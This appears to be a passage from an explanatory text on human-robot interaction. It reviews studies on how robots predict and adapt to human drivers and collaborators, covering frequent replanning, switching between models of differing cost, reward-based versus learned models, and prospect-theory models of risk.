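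A longer plan is of little use if the person does something the model did not predict. Frequent replanning protects against this, takes less computation, and can make even a poor model useful. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) reports the online experiment with 234 people that Dragan describes. Each person moved a figure around a screen and worked with a robot to clear five or six targets as fast as possible. Either could clear some targets alone, but others required both to be there at once.

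The robot began by computing the fastest way to share out the targets, and assumed that the person would follow this plan. The study compared three ways of responding when they didn't:

- The *fixed* robot kept to its part of the plan unless this became impossible, for example because the person had already cleared its next target.
- The *reactive* robot computed a new plan each time the person reached a target.
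- The *predictive* robot worked out which target the person was heading for and computed a new plan while they were still on their way.

Everyone worked with all three robots on the same 15 layouts. Teams with the reactive robot finished significantly faster than teams with the fixed one, and people preferred the reactive robot, especially at the beginning. The predictive robot did better still. For half the participants, it learned the person's chosen target immediately. For the rest, it had to infer the target from noisy movements and sometimes guessed wrong. Wrong guesses slowed the team and lowered people's ratings of the robot, but the predictive robot still did better than the two that did not predict.

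All three robots wrongly assumed that people would act optimally for the rest of the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that this error mattered less when the robot adapted quickly, because it acted on only a small part of each prediction before correcting it. They also suggest that an adapted plan is closer to what the person expects the robot to do, which makes the person's next move easier to predict. The size of the improvement may not be typical, since they chose layouts where they expected the reactive and predictive robots to perform differently.

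Mistakes also did little harm in that setting, because the person and the robot had the same goal and a bad choice delayed them by only a few seconds. On a road, how much replanning helps depends on whether the robot can still change course. Suppose a driver brakes 2 metres per second squared less than the robot predicted. The predicted position is wrong by 1 centimetre after a tenth of a second, 25 centimetres after half a second and 4 metres after two seconds. A robot that replans ten times a second detects the error while it is tiny. If the robot is still in its own lane, it can back off. If it is halfway into the next lane and another car has filled the space it left, knowing the driver's true position may not help.

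Replanning also leaves the model unchanged, which is why Fisac and colleagues' two-second planner made the same wrong prediction at every step. A robot has to learn from each error as well as replan.

### Using a better model only when it matters

A robot that replans ten times a second has a tenth of a second to compute each plan, and more realistic models of people take longer to compute. Sripathy and colleagues let the robot switch between three models of a driver. The first and fastest treats the driver as an obstacle moving at constant speed. The second assumes the driver plans but expects the robot to hold its course, and the third assumes the driver knows the robot's plan. Planning takes about twice as long with the second model as with the first, and about four times as long with the third.

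The robot switches from model $M_1$ to model $M_2$ when the expected gain in reward is worth more than the extra computing time:

$$\hat{r}_R(M_2) - r_R(M_1) \;>\; \lambda\,\big[T(M_2) - T(M_1)\big].$$

Here $r_R(M_1)$ is the reward with the current model, $\hat{r}_R(M_2)$ is the estimated reward with the alternative, $T$ is planning time, and $\lambda$ is the weight the designer gives to planning time. If the planning times are 1, 2 and 4 units and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the robot will switch from the fastest model to the slowest when the estimated gain in reward is more than 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the gain must be more than 1.8.

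The robot can't compute the exact gain from switching to a better model without planning with that model, which is the computation it is trying to avoid. Instead, it uses a quadratic approximation around its current plan to estimate how its next action would change. For this estimate, it substitutes the driver's latest real action for the better model's prediction. When it switches up, it goes straight to the best model available, because stepping up gradually could take too long in an emergency. It steps down one model at a time.

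Switching between models saves more planning time when less of the drive involves close interaction. In a hypothetical 50-step drive, a robot that uses the slower model only for a ten-step merge needs 80 units of planning time, compared with 200 if it used that model throughout. The robot also needs some time to decide when to switch, but Sripathy and colleagues found that this added little.

The method was tested in three simulated scenes, each with 30 starting positions. In one, cones narrowed the road so that either the robot or the driver had to yield. Another was the merge into a gap too small for the car. In both of these scenes, the switching robot earned nearly as much reward as it would have with the best model, and spent much less time computing.

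Switching between models did less well in the third scene, where a driver wanted to enter the robot's lane and the robot could help by making space. The robot had to act first, and the benefit came only when the driver moved in. The switching rule compares rewards only one step ahead, so it undervalued the better model and sometimes switched late. Sripathy and colleagues suggest replacing the one-step reward with a learned estimate of longer-term value, much as Fisac and colleagues did for driving. Sripathy and colleagues also had to choose $\lambda$ separately for each scene, with values from 0.01 to 5, and a robot on a real road would need a way to set it without knowing what scene comes next.

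### Learning reactions without a reward function

Even the best model in that set assumes that people maximise reward. A robot could instead use a neural network that learns from examples how people respond, without assuming anything about what they want. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction) in January 2019. They used simulated drivers, so they could choose how wrong the reward-maximising model would be.

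The robot started behind another car and did best if it could get the driver to move aside. At first, the simulated driver planned five steps ahead and knew the robot's plan, exactly as the reward model assumed, so the robot only had to learn the reward weights. The network needed about a hundred times as much data to do nearly as well. It also needed data from the robot's own encounters with the driver. When the network learned only from recordings of the driver near other cars, the robot never passed.

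Recordings were not enough because a robot that plans with a network soon creates situations that the recordings do not contain. The network predicts less reliably there, and each error can lead to an even less familiar situation. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the horizon could quadruple it. A reward model predicts better in new situations because a driver who dislikes crowding will dislike it there too.

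Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in ways that contradicted the reward model, and gave each method up to 2,500 samples of data.

| How the simulated driver differed | Which method earned the robot more |
|---|---|
| **Could not see cars in blind spots** | Reward model |
| **Disliked having cars in blind spots** | Reward model |
| **Swerved away if the robot angled towards their lane** | Reward model |
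| **Could steer and accelerate only half as hard** | Reward model |
| **Judged distance differently along and across the road** | Network, after 900 samples |
| **Planned one step ahead instead of five** | Network, after 500 samples |
| **Drove slowly and stopped if a car came close behind** | Network, by a wide margin |

Some of the reward model's successes are less impressive than they look. For example, the model ignored blind spots, but this hardly mattered because a robot coming from behind spends almost no time in the driver's blind spot.

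The driver who planned one step ahead directly tests the effect of a wrong horizon, because the reward model assumed that every driver planned five steps ahead. After about 250 samples, the robot with the reward model had settled on changing lanes to get past, while the robot with the network was still hitting the other car. By 2,500 samples, the robot with the network had learned that it could force this driver out of the lane, which earned it more reward. Because of the five-step assumption, the robot with the reward model could not have learned this from any amount of data.

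*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a later revision of the same paper, reports a flaw in the original task. When a robot approaches from behind, most wrong predictions still have the driver getting out of its way, so they lead to the right plan. The revision put the robot in front of the driver in the middle of three lanes, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. The robot did best if it merged left in front of the driver, which required predicting that the driver would make room.

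The networks did worse in this task. Even a network that learned from its own encounters did not improve, apparently because the robot never tried the manoeuvre that would have revealed how the driver responds. The network succeeded only when the researchers gave it examples of a robot already driving optimally. The reward model again needed less data, could learn from ordinary recordings, and transferred better to drivers outside its training data.

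But Swamy and colleagues also found that the reward model's robustness was partly luck. When its assumptions were wrong, its predictions were not necessarily better than the network's, but their errors happened to do little harm to a robot planning over a short horizon. This complicates the evidence from every study that judges a model of people by how well the robot performs. A robot can merge successfully despite a bad prediction, and the same prediction might lead to a crash with a different reward or a longer horizon.

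Both versions used simulated drivers, most of whom still maximised some reward, which favours the reward model. With real people, direct imitation beat Kim and colleagues' reward-based methods, though the test covered only situations like those the methods had learned from. Choudhury and colleagues propose that a robot rely on assumptions about rewards when it has little data and on learned behaviour when it has plenty.

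### People who misjudge risk or ignore the robot

Even a driver with a long horizon and a well-chosen reward function may prefer the worse of two options when the outcome is uncertain. The noisily rational model can't represent this preference because it always makes the better option more likely. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities.

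Researchers asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they accelerated and the light turned red, or a late-return fine if they stopped. The light turned red 95 per cent of the time in one version and 5 per cent in the other. The researchers also varied how much people knew about these odds and whether they had to answer within eight seconds. In all conditions, more people chose to stop than to accelerate, even though accelerating was the better choice when the light rarely turned red.

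Prospect theory explains this by letting small probabilities count for more than they should. For losses, a probability $p$ has the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\big(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\big)^{1/\delta}},$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean more distortion. Suppose the fine for a late return is $40. A 5 per cent chance of a $500 ticket costs $25 on average, so a noisily rational driver will probably accelerate. With $\delta = 0.7$, the driver treats 5 per cent as if it were about 11 per cent. The ticket then seems to cost about $55, so the driver is more likely to stop.

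Kwon and colleagues report that this model predicted people's choices more accurately than the noisily rational model. In a second study, people stacked cups alongside a robot arm. When the robot predicted that they would make safe but less rewarding choices, it kept out of their way better, the work went faster, and people preferred it. The researchers found that the theory matters most when the options have similar expected rewards.

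The traffic-light participants answered questions instead of driving, so the study doesn't show that drivers distort risks in the same way during a merge. The theory also has several more parameters to estimate for each person, and the robot needs a list of the outcomes the person has in mind and the probability of each.

A distorted view of risk can easily be mistaken for a short horizon. Suppose a driver behind the slow truck has a seven-step horizon and would gain 1 point by changing lanes, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a collision that would lose 50 points. The risk subtracts half a point on average, so changing lanes is still worthwhile. But with $\delta = 0.7$, the driver treats 1 per cent as nearly 4 per cent and subtracts 1.9 points, which leaves −0.9, so the driver stays behind the truck. A driver with a five-step horizon and no fear of a collision values the lane change at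 −1 and also stays. The robot could tell them apart by observing what they do when the gap in the next lane widens enough to remove the risk without making the lane change any easier. The seven-step driver would then pull out, while the five-step driver would stay.

These models all assume that the person is taking the robot into account. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) presents a planner for people who aren't paying attention to the robot. Even a driver who looks far ahead and judges risks correctly won't react to a merging car they haven't noticed. The forecast that treats the driver as a moving obstacle is then correct, and the cautious move in the quadratic example is better than the bold one.
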